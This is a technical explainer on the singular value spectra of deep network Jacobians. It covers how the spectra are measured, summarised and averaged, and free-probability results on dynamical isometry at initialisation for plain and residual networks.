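# How the Jacobian spectra of deep networks change during training, and when they concentrate as width and depth grow

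## The Jacobian of a deep network and how its spectrum is measured

A deep neural network passes its input through a sequence of simpler functions called layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit some data. The Jacobian of the network is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. It describes how the output responds to a small change in the input, and its singular values measure how much the network stretches or shrinks such changes along a set of perpendicular directions.

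Training depends on these singular values because it sends error signals backwards through the same matrices. When the singular values are very large or very small, the signals explode or fade out before they reach the early layers. Some networks learn orders of magnitude faster when all the singular values start close to one (dynamical isometry), as Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018) explain in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*. Training then moves the singular values away from where they started. It is harder to say how they move, whether they move smoothly or in jumps, and whether a second run from other random weights would give the same result. Most exact theorems concern networks before training or networks without the nonlinear function, and few people have followed the Jacobian of a large network through a whole training run. Much of the evidence comes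 from related matrices, so the matrices need to be defined carefully.

### Layers, gates and products

Take a network with $L$ layers. Layer $l$ receives the vector $x^{l-1}$ and computes

$$h^l = W^l x^{l-1} + b^l, \qquad x^l = \phi(h^l),$$

where $W^l$ is the weight matrix, $b^l$ a vector of offsets called biases, and $\phi$ the activation function. The number of entries in $x^l$ is the width of the layer, and $L$ is the depth of the network. A common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero.

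By the chain rule, the layer-wise Jacobian is $D^l W^l$. Here $D^l$ is the gate, a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of $\phi$ at each entry of $h^l$. For ReLU the slopes are ones and zeros, so each neuron either passes a small change on or blocks it. The end-to-end Jacobian is the product of these matrices, with the last layer on the left and the first on the right:

$$J = \prod_{l=L}^{1} D^l W^l .$$

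Many networks apply no activation function in the last layer, which replaces $D^L$ by the identity.

A network's Jacobian changes with the input because its gates do, although the weights are the same for every input. In a ReLU network, the input space divides into regions where the gates stay fixed. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on this property. For a fixed pattern of open and shut gates, the Jacobian is exactly a product of weight matrices and zero-one masks.

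In most large modern networks, a skip connection adds a block's input $x^l$ to the output of its branch $f_l$, so $x^{l+1} = x^l + f_l(x^l)$. The block's layer-wise Jacobian is then $I + R_l$, where the residual Jacobian $R_l$ is the derivative of $f_l$ alone. Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, measure $R_l$ in image classifiers. Some of their networks apply an activation function after the addition, and for those they multiply the branch's derivative by that function's slope. $R_l$ and $I + R_l$ can have very different spectra. If $R_l$ is diagonal with entries 0.1 and 0.001, it stretches one direction a hundred times as much as the other, while $I + R_l$ has entries 1.1 and 1.001 and stretches both almost equally.

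### Singular values as the axes of an ellipsoid

Any matrix $J$ has a singular value decomposition, or SVD. It consists of perpendicular unit vectors $v_i$ in input space, perpendicular unit vectors $u_i$ in output space, and numbers $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ with $Jv_i = \sigma_i u_i$. A small sphere of inputs around a point maps to an ellipsoid of outputs, whose axes point along the $u_i$ and have half-lengths of $\sigma_i$ times the sphere's radius.

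A network with two layers of two ReLU neurons is enough to see this. Let

$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the input $(2,1)$ the first layer computes $h^1 = (3,1)$ and the second $h^2 = (7,2)$. All four numbers are positive, so every gate is open and

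$$J = W^2 W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are the square roots of 8 and 2, about 2.83 and 1.41. A circle of inputs with radius 0.01 becomes an ellipse with half-axes 0.0283 and 0.0141.

With the same weights but the input moved to $(1,2)$, the first layer gives $h^1 = (3,-1)$, so the second neuron's gate shuts. The Jacobian becomes $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, with singular values 2.83 and 0, and maps the same circle to a line segment.

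The singular values of a product of layer Jacobians depend on whether the directions that one layer stretches most feed into the directions that the next layer stretches most, so they are not in general the products of the layers' singular values. For example, if one layer doubles only the first coordinate and the next doubles only the second, together they stretch every direction by two, although the product of their largest singular values is four. Much of the theory of training is about when these directions come to align.

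### Describing a whole spectrum

For a matrix with thousands of singular values, the natural summary is the empirical spectral distribution, which puts a weight of $1/N$ on each of the $N$ values. Theorists usually work with the squares, which are the eigenvalues of $JJ^\top$, because the moments of the squares are traces:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i^{2k} = \frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}\,(JJ^\top)^k .$$

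In the example with all gates open, the squared singular values are 8 and 2, so $m_1 = 5$, $m_2 = 34$, and their variance is $m_2 - m_1^2 = 9$.

The singular values of a large random matrix typically fill an interval more or less continuously. These values form the bulk, and any isolated values beyond its edge are outliers. Outliers barely affect the spectral distribution, since three of them in a matrix of width 3,000 carry a thousandth of the weight. A theorem that the distribution converges to some limit therefore does not determine the largest singular value, which is often the one of practical interest.

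Effective rank summarizes the spectrum in one number, roughly the count of directions that matter. It is usually computed by turning the spectrum into probabilities $p_i$ and taking the exponential of their entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$. The original definition, by Roy and Vetterli, forms the probabilities by dividing each singular value by the sum of all the singular values. A second definition divides each squared singular value by the sum of squares, and Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) use it for language models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. Thépaut and Verzelen (2021) describe both definitions in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*. When all the non-zero singular values are equal, both effective ranks equal the ordinary rank.

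The two versions of effective rank can differ widely when a few singular values dominate. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. Normalising the values gives an effective rank of about 88, and normalising their squares gives about 20. Two other common indices are even lower. The participation ratio, $(\sum\sigma_i^2)^2/\sum\sigma_i^4$, is 3.9, and the stable rank, $\sum\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, is 2.0. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) proves that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy-based effective rank computed from the same probabilities, and calls the two similar in what they describe. In this example, however, they differ by a factor of five. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same formula.

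### Training, and four other matrices

Let $\theta$ be the list of all weights and biases, and let the loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ measure how badly the network's outputs fit the data. Gradient descent changes $\theta$ in small steps against the gradient of the loss, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit as $\eta \to 0$, where $\theta$ follows the differential equation $\dot\theta = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. Most theorems use gradient flow, while most experiments use finite steps on random batches of data. During training, the Jacobian at a given input changes because the weight matrices drift and gates occasionally switch on or off.

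Results about other matrices, especially the weight matrix, are easy to mistake for results about the Jacobian. A weight matrix has one spectrum, while a layer-wise Jacobian has one for each input, and the two agree only when every slope in the gate is one. In the example, both singular values of $W^1$ are 1.41, but at the input $(1,2)$ the layer-wise Jacobian $D^1W^1$ has singular values 1.41 and 0.

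A second related matrix is the parameter Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters $\theta$ instead of the input. Stacking these derivatives for all training examples gives a matrix $J_\theta$, and $J_\theta J_\theta^\top$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this kernel, which determines how fast the network learns. Under gradient flow on squared error with a constant kernel, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$. In general the kernel is random at initialization and changes during training, but the paper proved that it becomes deterministic and stays constant when the hidden layers are infinitely wide.

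The two kinds of Jacobian share parts. The derivative of the output with respect to the weights of layer $l$ combines the Jacobian of everything above that layer with the activations entering it. For networks without activation functions, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) write the whole kernel as a sum of such pairs, one for each layer, in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*.

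Their main subject is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, limits how large a stable step can be. For squared error late in training, $J_\theta^\top J_\theta$ divided by the number of examples approximates the Hessian well, and it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the NTK scaled the same way. In a two-layer linear network whose inputs have unit variance in every direction, Singh and colleagues find that these eigenvalues are sums of squared singular values, one from each layer. The end-to-end Jacobian depends on products of the layers' singular values instead. If the layers' leading directions line up and their top singular values are 4 and 1, the end-to-end Jacobian has top singular value 4 and the sharpness is $16 + 1 = 17$. If both layers have top singular value 2, the Jacobian's top singular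 value is still 4, but the sharpness is $4 + 4 = 8$. So a change in sharpness during training need not mean that the input-output Jacobian has changed. Unlike singular values, Hessian eigenvalues can also be negative, as in the estimate for a 120-billion-parameter language model in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026).

The last of the four is the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones, which Belrose and Scherlis (2024) call the training Jacobian in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*. For a small digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, they found about 500 singular values above one, about 3,000 extremely close to one, and about 750 below one. Training therefore amplified some perturbations of the starting weights, left most almost unchanged, and shrank the rest. This spectrum describes the training process, and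 the network's response to its inputs does not constrain it.

### How to measure the spectrum

The direct method is to compute every entry of $J$ and take its SVD. Automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients used in training, produces one row of $J$ per backward pass, and a full SVD of an $N \times N$ matrix takes on the order of $N^3$ operations. This is feasible for single layers of a mid-sized language model. Fernando and Guitchounts computed 1,000 Jacobians, one per text sample, for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix. They fed each layer a single token (a word or word fragment), so the attention mechanism had no earlier tokens to draw information from. The matrices are therefore exact for single-token input but leave out the effect of context.

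The "detached" Jacobian in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) is computed by holding the nonlinear parts of the network constant at the values they take for a given input. Multiplying it by that input reproduces the output. Unlike the true Jacobian, it omits how those parts would respond to a change of input. The two are equal for a ReLU network without biases, but generally differ for a transformer.

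When $J$ is too big to write down, automatic differentiation can still compute the Jacobian-vector product $Jv$ for any $v$ and the vector-Jacobian product $J^\top u$ for any $u$. Each product takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Power iteration uses only these products. It starts from some $v$, then repeatedly computes $J^\top J v$ and rescales the result to unit length. The vector turns towards $v_1$, and the length of $Jv$ approaches $\sigma_1$. In the two-neuron example with all gates open, starting from $v = (1,0)$ gives successive estimates of 2.236, 2.765 and 2.824; the true value is 2.828.

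Convergence is that quick only because $\sigma_2$ is half of $\sigma_1$. With $\sigma_2/\sigma_1 = 0.99$, the unwanted component shrinks by about two per cent a step, and the estimate of $\sigma_1$ can stop changing long before the singular vector is accurate. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) uses the method, with at most ten iterations, on a network that applies the same computation repeatedly. Of its 1,100 measurements, 98.6% met a test based on relative changes in $\sigma_1$, which is good evidence that the singular values are accurate but weaker evidence that the singular vectors are.

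Randomised SVD computes several leading singular values at once. It multiplies $J$ by a few random vectors, finds an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the results, and decomposes the much smaller matrix $Q^\top J$. Repeated multiplications make the basis more accurate. In the convolutional networks of Li and Papyan, a residual Jacobian has $N = 16{,}384$ rows and columns. With 20 iterations and 10 to 30 singular vectors, the leading term in the operation count is between 1/80 and 1/27 of $N^3$. The approximation can be checked by shrinking the network until a full SVD is possible and comparing the results, as *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026) does for a parameter Jacobian.

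These methods give little information about the rest of the spectrum. Thirty leading values out of 16,384 do not determine the shape of the bulk or the smallest singular value, and they determine an effective rank only if the remaining values are negligible. Small singular values are hard to compute accurately even when the whole matrix is available. Some programs decompose $JJ^\top$ because it can be much smaller than $J$, but this squares the ratio of largest to smallest singular value. *Sven* (2026), which describes an optimiser built on such decompositions, notes that the smallest values the optimiser keeps lose about half their significant digits. In single precision, which carries about seven digits, this approach cannot accurately compute the smallest singular values of a matrix whose singular values span a factor of $10^4$.

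### Three averages

Published curves of singular values nearly always show averages over singular values, inputs, random seeds, or some combination of these. An average over singular values, such as $m_1$, summarises a single matrix. An average over inputs summarises a single network with fixed weights. An average over random seeds summarises several networks, each with its own random initial weights and, after training, its own order of data. A narrow band across 1,000 inputs to Llama 3.1 8B is therefore no evidence about what a second training run of the same model would give.

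With inputs there is also the question of what to average. In the two-neuron network, the input $(1,2)$ gives a Jacobian with singular values 2.83 and 0. The input $(1,-2)$ shuts the other first-layer gate and gives $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$, with 1.41 and 0. Averaging the two spectra gives 2.12 and 0. Averaging the two matrices first gives

$$\bar J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

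whose singular values are 1.41 and 0.71. The network destroys one direction completely at each of these inputs, and the averaged Jacobian shows no sign of it. Cancellation can be total: quarter-turns to the left and to the right both have singular values 1 and 1, and their mean is the zero matrix. The top singular value of the averaged matrix can never exceed the average of the top singular values, and the smaller ones can go either way. Fernando and Guitchounts use both kinds of average, taking condition numbers (the ratio of largest to smallest singular value) from the separate matrices and eigenvalues from the mean Jacobian, and the two sets of figures describe different things.

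### Self-averaging

Whether one seed is enough is a question physicists met first, in materials with random impurities. No two samples are alike, and yet a large sample usually has the same measured properties as any other. The standard criterion, as Wiseman and Domany (1995) state it in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, is that the relative variance across samples vanishes as the system grows:

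$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{(\mathbb{E}X)^2} \to 0 .$$

A quantity $X$ with this property is called self-averaging. This usually follows from the central limit theorem. If a large sample behaves like $n$ nearly independent pieces and $X$ is an average over them, the variance of $X$ falls like $1/n$, which physicists call strong self-averaging. A slower decline is called weak self-averaging. The argument fails when distant pieces are correlated. In simulations of a disordered magnet, Wiseman and Domany found that the magnetisation was strongly self-averaging away from the critical point but not self-averaging at it.

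For a neural network, the samples are random seeds. "As the system grows" is ambiguous because width and depth can grow separately or together, and whether $X$ concentrates depends on which. The ratio is also meaningless when the mean of $X$ is zero, as it can be for a logarithm, so the standard deviation must then be compared with some other scale.

Depth causes trouble because it multiplies. In a network of width one, each layer-wise Jacobian is a single number and the end-to-end Jacobian is their product. Let each of $L$ factors be 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability and independently. The average factor is 1, so the average of the product $P$ is 1 at every depth. The average square of a factor is 1.25, which gives

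$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(P)}{(\mathbb{E}P)^2} = 1.25^L - 1 .$$

At fifty layers this is about 70,000, and it keeps growing exponentially with depth, so the product $P$ is not self-averaging. But the growth rate per layer, $\frac{1}{L}\log P$, is self-averaging, because it is an average of $L$ independent terms with mean $-0.144$ and its relative variance is about $14.6/L$.

A typical product of fifty factors has 25 of each kind and equals about 0.00075. The average is 1, and about half of it comes from products with at least 38 large factors, which occur only about once in 6,500 draws. Someone who trained a hundred such networks would most likely report a mean far below the true one. *Phase transitions in two-dimensional random Potts models*, a review of disordered magnets, includes a similar numerical experiment, also with fifty two-valued factors. Estimates of the moments of a sum settled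 quickly, while estimates of the product's moments, especially the high moments, kept rising as the number of draws increased, up to ten million.

A common approximation treats $\log P$ as exactly Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, which gives an average product of $e^{\mu + s^2/2}$. *Topological entropy of stationary three-dimensional turbulence* (2025) derives the formula this way. For the fifty factors above, the formula gives 1.42 instead of the true value of 1, and for five hundred it gives about 34. The error arises because the central limit theorem describes only the middle of the distribution of $\log P$, while the average of $P$ depends on the tail.

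With wider layers, the factors of the Jacobian are matrices that do not commute. Each ordered singular value of their product has its own exponential growth rate per layer, and the limit of that rate as depth grows is its Lyapunov exponent.

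## The spectrum before training in very wide networks

Random matrices become simpler to analyze as they grow. The first exact results on Jacobian spectra therefore take the width $N$ to infinity with the number of layers $L$ fixed, and only then increase $L$. Taking the limits in this order averages out the randomness of the weights before depth can amplify it.

The results below concern the end-to-end Jacobian of a network with $N$ neurons in every layer and random weights, either Gaussian or orthogonal. Gaussian weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. An orthogonal weight matrix is $\sigma_w$ times a uniformly random rotation or reflection, so all its singular values equal $\sigma_w$. The biases are independent and Gaussian, with variance $\sigma_b^2$.

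### The mean squared singular value

Each entry of $h^l$ is a sum of many small random terms, so in a wide layer the entries look like draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Let $q^l$ be its variance. Squaring and averaging the layer equation gives

$$q^l = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The variance determines how steep the activation function is at a typical neuron, and so it also determines the factor

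$$\chi_l = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^l}\,z)^2\big],$$

which is the mean squared singular value of the layer-wise Jacobian $D^lW^l$.

These factors multiply from layer to layer. Let $A$ be the matrix $JJ^\top$ for the first $l-1$ layers, with mean eigenvalue $m$. Adding layer $l$ turns it into $D^l W^l A (W^l)^\top D^l$. The average of $W^l A (W^l)^\top$ over the weights is $\sigma_w^2 m$ times the identity, because random weights favour no direction. The mean eigenvalue of the new matrix is then $\sigma_w^2 m$ times the mean squared slope, or $\chi_l m$. Repeating this for every layer gives

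$$m_1 = \chi_1 \chi_2 \cdots \chi_L .$$

The argument assumes that the gates are independent of the weights that feed them. This is false in any finite network, but the error vanishes as the width grows.

In many networks, $q^l$ settles at a fixed point $q^*$ within a few layers. All the factors then equal the same $\chi$, and the mean squared singular value is $\chi^L$. For ReLU, half the slopes are one and half are zero at any variance, so $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$. Over a hundred layers, the mean squared singular value falls to about 0.00003 if $\sigma_w^2 = 1.8$ and grows to about 14,000 if $\sigma_w^2 = 2.2$.

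$\chi$ also determines whether two nearby inputs converge or separate as they pass through the network. When $\chi<1$, in the ordered phase, they converge, and error signals vanish exponentially as they propagate backwards. When $\chi>1$, in the chaotic phase, the inputs separate and error signals explode. Critical initialisation is the boundary $\chi=1$. For ReLU, this is the single point $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, $\sigma_b = 0$. For tanh, it is a curve in the plane of $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ that ends at $\sigma_w = 1$, $\sigma_b = 0$, and $q^*$ falls to zero along the curve towards this endpoint.

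Squared singular values with a mean of one can be distributed in many ways. A matrix whose 100 squared singular values all equal 1 has the same mean as a matrix with one equal to 100 and the other 99 equal to 0, but the two transmit error signals very differently.

### Freeness and the S-transform

*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) uses free probability, a theory of large random matrices that do not commute, to account for how the layers' singular directions line up. Roughly, two large matrices are asymptotically free when their directions are as unrelated as if one of them had been rotated uniformly at random.

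Let $\tau(A)$ be the large-$N$ limit of $\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}A$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are asymptotically free if $\tau$ vanishes on every product that alternates between centred polynomials in $A$ and centred polynomials in $B$, where centring a polynomial means subtracting its own $\tau$ so that it has mean zero. For example, if $a = A-\tau(A)$ and $b = B-\tau(B)$, then freeness gives $\tau(abab) = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ were independent random numbers, the average of $abab$ would instead be the average of $a^2$ times the average of $b^2$.

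This one identity already shows how the spread of the spectrum grows. Suppose $\tau(A)=\tau(B)=1$, and expand $\tau(ABAB)$ with $A = 1+a$ and $B = 1+b$. Every mixed term vanishes, which leaves

$$\tau(ABAB) = 1 + \tau(a^2) + \tau(b^2).$$

When two free factors have spectra with mean one, the variance of their product's spectrum is the sum of their variances. For other means, the same holds for relative variance, which is the variance divided by the squared mean. If each layer has a relative variance of 0.25, the product of fifty free layers has a relative variance of 12.5, because the mixing of directions between layers keeps the growth linear in depth. If the layers were instead diagonal matrices with independent entries, their relative variances would compound to about 70,000, as in the network of width one.

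To find the whole spectrum one needs the S-transform, which turns products of free matrices into products of functions. The calculation has five steps.

1. Collect the moments of the spectrum in the function $M(z) = \sum_{k\ge1} m_k/z^k$.
2. Invert it, so that $M^{-1}(y)$ is the $z$ at which $M(z)=y$.
3. Form $S(y) = \dfrac{1+y}{y\,M^{-1}(y)}$.
4. Multiply. For free matrices, $S_{AB}(y) = S_A(y)\,S_B(y)$.
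5. Go back from $S$ to $M$, set $G(z) = (1+M(z))/z$, and read off the density of eigenvalues at $\lambda$ as $-\frac{1}{\pi}$ times the imaginary part of $G$ just above the real axis at $\lambda$.

Moments are traces, and a trace does not change when one moves the last factor of a product to the front. For a Jacobian the factors therefore separate completely:

$$S_{JJ^\top} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} S_{(D^l)^2}\; S_{W^l (W^l)^\top}.$$

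### Gaussian weights without an activation function

The simplest case is a linear network, with $\phi(h)=h$ and $\sigma_w = 1$, where $J$ is a product of $L$ Gaussian matrices. For a single one of them the moments of $WW^\top$ are the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on. Steps 2 and 3 give $M^{-1}(y) = (1+y)^2/y$ and $S(y) = 1/(1+y)$. For $L$ layers, then,

$$S_{JJ^\top}(y) = (1+y)^{-L}, \qquad M^{-1}_{JJ^\top}(y) = \frac{(1+y)^{L+1}}{y} = \frac1y + (L+1) + \cdots$$

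For any spectrum, this series begins with $m_1/y + m_2/m_1$. Matching terms gives $m_1 = 1$ and $m_2 = L+1$, so the squared singular values have mean 1 and variance $L$.

The upper edge comes from the same formula. To the right of the largest eigenvalue $M(z)$ decreases towards zero, so its inverse decreases as $y$ rises from zero, and it stops decreasing exactly at the edge. Setting the derivative of $(1+y)^{L+1}/y$ to zero gives $y = 1/L$, and

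$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L} \approx eL .$$

The edge is 4 for one layer, 28.5 for ten and 273 for a hundred. The largest singular value is the square root of the edge, so it is about 16.5 at a hundred layers and grows like the square root of depth.

Most of the singular values shrink as depth grows. Determinants multiply, so the average logarithm of the squared singular values adds up over layers. For one large square Gaussian matrix that average is $-1$, and for $L$ layers it is $-L$. At ten layers the arithmetic mean of the squared singular values is still 1, but their geometric mean is $e^{-10}$, about 0.00005. A few large singular values keep the arithmetic mean at 1, while the network shrinks nearly all other directions.

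A linear network with orthogonal weights avoids these problems because its Jacobian is a product of orthogonal matrices. Such a product is also orthogonal, so every singular value is exactly one at every depth.

### Gates and orthogonal weights

The activation function also spreads out the singular values, because some neurons pass changes on and others do not. ReLU and hard tanh (the identity between $-1$ and $1$, constant outside) both have slopes of zero or one. If $p$ is the fraction of neurons with slope one, the squared slopes have relative variance $(1-p)/p$, and criticality requires $\sigma_w^2 = 1/p$. A Gaussian weight matrix adds a relative variance of one per layer, while an orthogonal one adds none. At criticality, the variance of the squared singular values is the sum of these contributions over all layers.

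| Activation | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $L$ | $0$ |
| ReLU ($p=\tfrac12$) | $2L$ | $L$ |
| Hard tanh | $L/p$ | $L(1-p)/p$ |

The largest squared singular value also grows linearly with depth, as $eL/p$ for Gaussian weights and $eL(1-p)/p$ for orthogonal ones. A deep ReLU network with orthogonal weights is thus about as badly conditioned as a linear network with Gaussian weights. Changing $\sigma_w$ doesn't help, because ReLU's derivative is zero for half the units whatever the value of $\sigma_w$.

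With hard tanh, one can choose $p$ by setting $q^*$, because $p$ is the probability that a Gaussian variable of variance $q^*$ falls between $-1$ and $1$. It approaches one as $q^*$ shrinks. With orthogonal weights and a hundred layers, the spectrum's variance is about 46 at $q^*=1$ and 0.16 at $q^*=0.1$. Pennington and colleagues concluded that orthogonal hard-tanh networks can have dynamical isometry up to any chosen depth $L$, provided $p$ is about $1-1/L$. But then only about $1/L$ of the neurons in each layer are outside the linear range, so the network starts out close to a linear one.

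In their 2018 paper, Pennington and colleagues let $q^*$ shrink in proportion to $1/L$, so that the variance of the squared singular values stays fixed at $\sigma_0^2$ as the depth grows. The whole distribution then converges to a limit that depends on the activation function only through how the slopes approach one. Smooth functions such as the error function share one limit, and piecewise linear functions such as hard tanh share another. With $\sigma_0^2 = 1/4$, the singular values in the smooth case all lie between 0.57 and 1.56, while the piecewise linear case has a spike at 1.13 and a continuous part below 0.82. Their formula implies that the spike has weight $1-\sigma_0^2$, so three quarters of the singular values are equal and the rest extend down towards zero. The spectra of orthogonal networks of width 1,000 approached both limits as depth increased. The paper also proves that only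 orthogonal weights allow such a limit when the slope at zero is one, since any spread in the singular values of $W$ accumulates without bound.

### Isometry and learning speed

To find out whether the spread of singular values affects training, Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared tanh with $\sigma_w^2 = 1.05$, tanh with $\sigma_w^2=2$, and ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, each with Gaussian and with orthogonal weights. They tuned the biases to make every network critical, so the mean squared singular value was one in each and only the shape of the spectrum differed. They trained each network with each of four optimisers for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,000 images. They chose the learning rate for each combination by grid search and averaged the curves over 30 random initialisations.

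The orthogonal tanh network with $\sigma_w^2 = 1.05$, the closest to isometry, learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks, and the ranking was the same for all four optimisers. The comparison across activation functions is hard to interpret, because a tanh network with small $q^*$ differs from a ReLU network in much besides its Jacobian. The comparison between Gaussian and orthogonal weights at the same $\sigma_w^2$ is easier to interpret. The theory predicts that orthogonal weights give a large benefit for tanh at 1.05 and little benefit in the other two cases, where the gates cause most of the spread, and the learning curves matched these predictions.

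In a second experiment, on orthogonal tanh networks with $q^* = 0.025$, the best learning rate fell as $1/L$ with depth $L$, and the number of steps to reach 25% accuracy grew only as $\sqrt L$. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on this task, so the $\sqrt L$ scaling describes the start of learning and may not hold for the time to reach a good solution. In deep linear networks with orthogonal weights, exact solutions give learning times that do not depend on depth.

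They also followed the Jacobian's singular values during training, again over 30 networks. Isometry lasted for some time after training began. The networks with the smallest $q^*$ started closest to isometry, but those with an intermediate $q^*$ preserved it best late in training. The intermediate value also gave the fastest learning and the highest test accuracy.

### Skip connections

Residual networks reach a similar state without orthogonal weights or tanh. In *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks*, Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2018) studied blocks of the form $x^l = x^{l-1} + \phi(W^lx^{l-1}+b^l)$, whose layer-wise Jacobian is $I + D^lW^l$. Reaching this state requires each weight's variance to be of order $1/(NL)$, smaller by a factor of $L$ than in an ordinary network.

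The addition rule for relative variances shows why this scaling works. Let the residual Jacobian $R = D^lW^l$ have mean squared singular value $c/L$. Then

$$(I+R)(I+R)^\top = I + R + R^\top + RR^\top .$$

The terms linear in $R$ have zero trace on average, so the mean squared singular value of one block is $1 + c/L$. The square of these terms contributes a variance of about $2c/L$. Over $L$ blocks, the mean squared singular value becomes $(1+c/L)^L \approx e^c$ and the relative variance becomes about $2c$, so neither depends on depth. If $c/L$ were instead fixed at 0.5 per block, a hundred blocks would multiply the mean squared singular value by more than $10^{17}$.

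Tarnowski and colleagues derived the full limiting distribution and found that it has the same form for every activation function, whose choice changes only one parameter. Their simulations matched this distribution with as few as ten layers of 500 neurons. These networks have dynamical isometry in the sense that their singular values cluster around one when $c$ is small. The singular values all equal one only in the limit $c\to0$, where the branches contribute nothing.

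### From assumption to theorem

The 2017 and 2018 calculations assume that the layers are asymptotically free. This needs proof because a layer's gates depend on its weights and on everything below it. Pastur justified the assumption for Gaussian weights with standard random matrix methods. Hanin and Nica, and separately Yang, also treated the Gaussian case.

*Almost Sure Asymptotic Freeness of Neural Network Jacobian with Orthogonal Weights* (Hayase, 2020) gives a proof for orthogonal weights that does not assume the gates and weights are independent. One step multiplies a weight matrix by an independent rotation, keeps the gates the same, and assumes that the joint distribution does not change. This step does not hold as written, because the gates depend on the original weight matrix. A fuller proof, published by Collins and Hayase in 2023, uses only rotations that leave the layer's input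 vector fixed, so the pre-activations and gates do not change.

These theorems help determine whether one random seed is enough. Hayase aimed to prove "almost sure" convergence, in which the spectrum of a single random network, and not only the average over many networks, approaches the predicted curve as width grows. With this kind of convergence, at fixed depth and before training, the average of any fixed bounded continuous function over the spectrum is self-averaging, meaning that it varies less between seeds as width grows.

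The largest singular value can be an outlier, so it needs a separate theorem. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) studies this value for ReLU networks of fixed depth, treating the gates as fair coin flips, independent of the weights and of one another. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that the largest singular value for a broad class of weight matrices approaches the value for independent Gaussian weights of variance $2/N$ as width grows, in the sense that their ratio converges to one in probability. The proof replaces one layer at a time with a Gaussian layer and bounds the change at each replacement.

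One application is pruning, the removal of weights to save memory and computation. Deleting each weight at random with probability $s$ multiplies the variance of the entries by $1-s$, and the largest singular value of the Jacobian falls like $(1-s)^{L/2}$. Removing 90% of the weights in a ten-layer network shrinks this singular value by a factor of 100,000. Multiplying the surviving weights by $(1-s)^{-1/2}$ restores the original limit.

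The right factor for rescaling the remaining weights depends on how the network is pruned. The 10% of Gaussian weights with the largest absolute values carry about 44% of the total variance, so keeping only those weights requires a factor of about 1.5. Keeping a random 10% requires 3.2. Using the larger factor after magnitude pruning would roughly double the Jacobian's norm at every layer. In simulations at width 256, Dadoun and colleagues found that their factor stabilised networks pruned by magnitude and the random-pruning factor did not.

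For random pruning, the theorem requires $1-s$ to be at least of order $(\log N)^9/N$. With a constant of one, that expression drops below one only at widths above ten trillion, so the theorem describes the infinite-width limit. The evidence for real widths comes from the simulations, where rescaling worked until the pruned fraction reached about 99%.

The other application allows weak correlations between weights. For Gaussian weights, the largest singular value keeps its limit if the correlation between any two entries of a layer's weight matrix is

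$$o\!\left(\frac{1}{N^{3/2}\log N}\right),$$

that is, if it shrinks faster than this expression as $N$ grows. At width 4,096 the expression is about $5\times10^{-7}$. In simulations at width 256 with a common correlation of $1.5\times10^{-5}$ or $6\times10^{-5}$, the Jacobian's norm stayed close to that of independent weights for about 40 layers.

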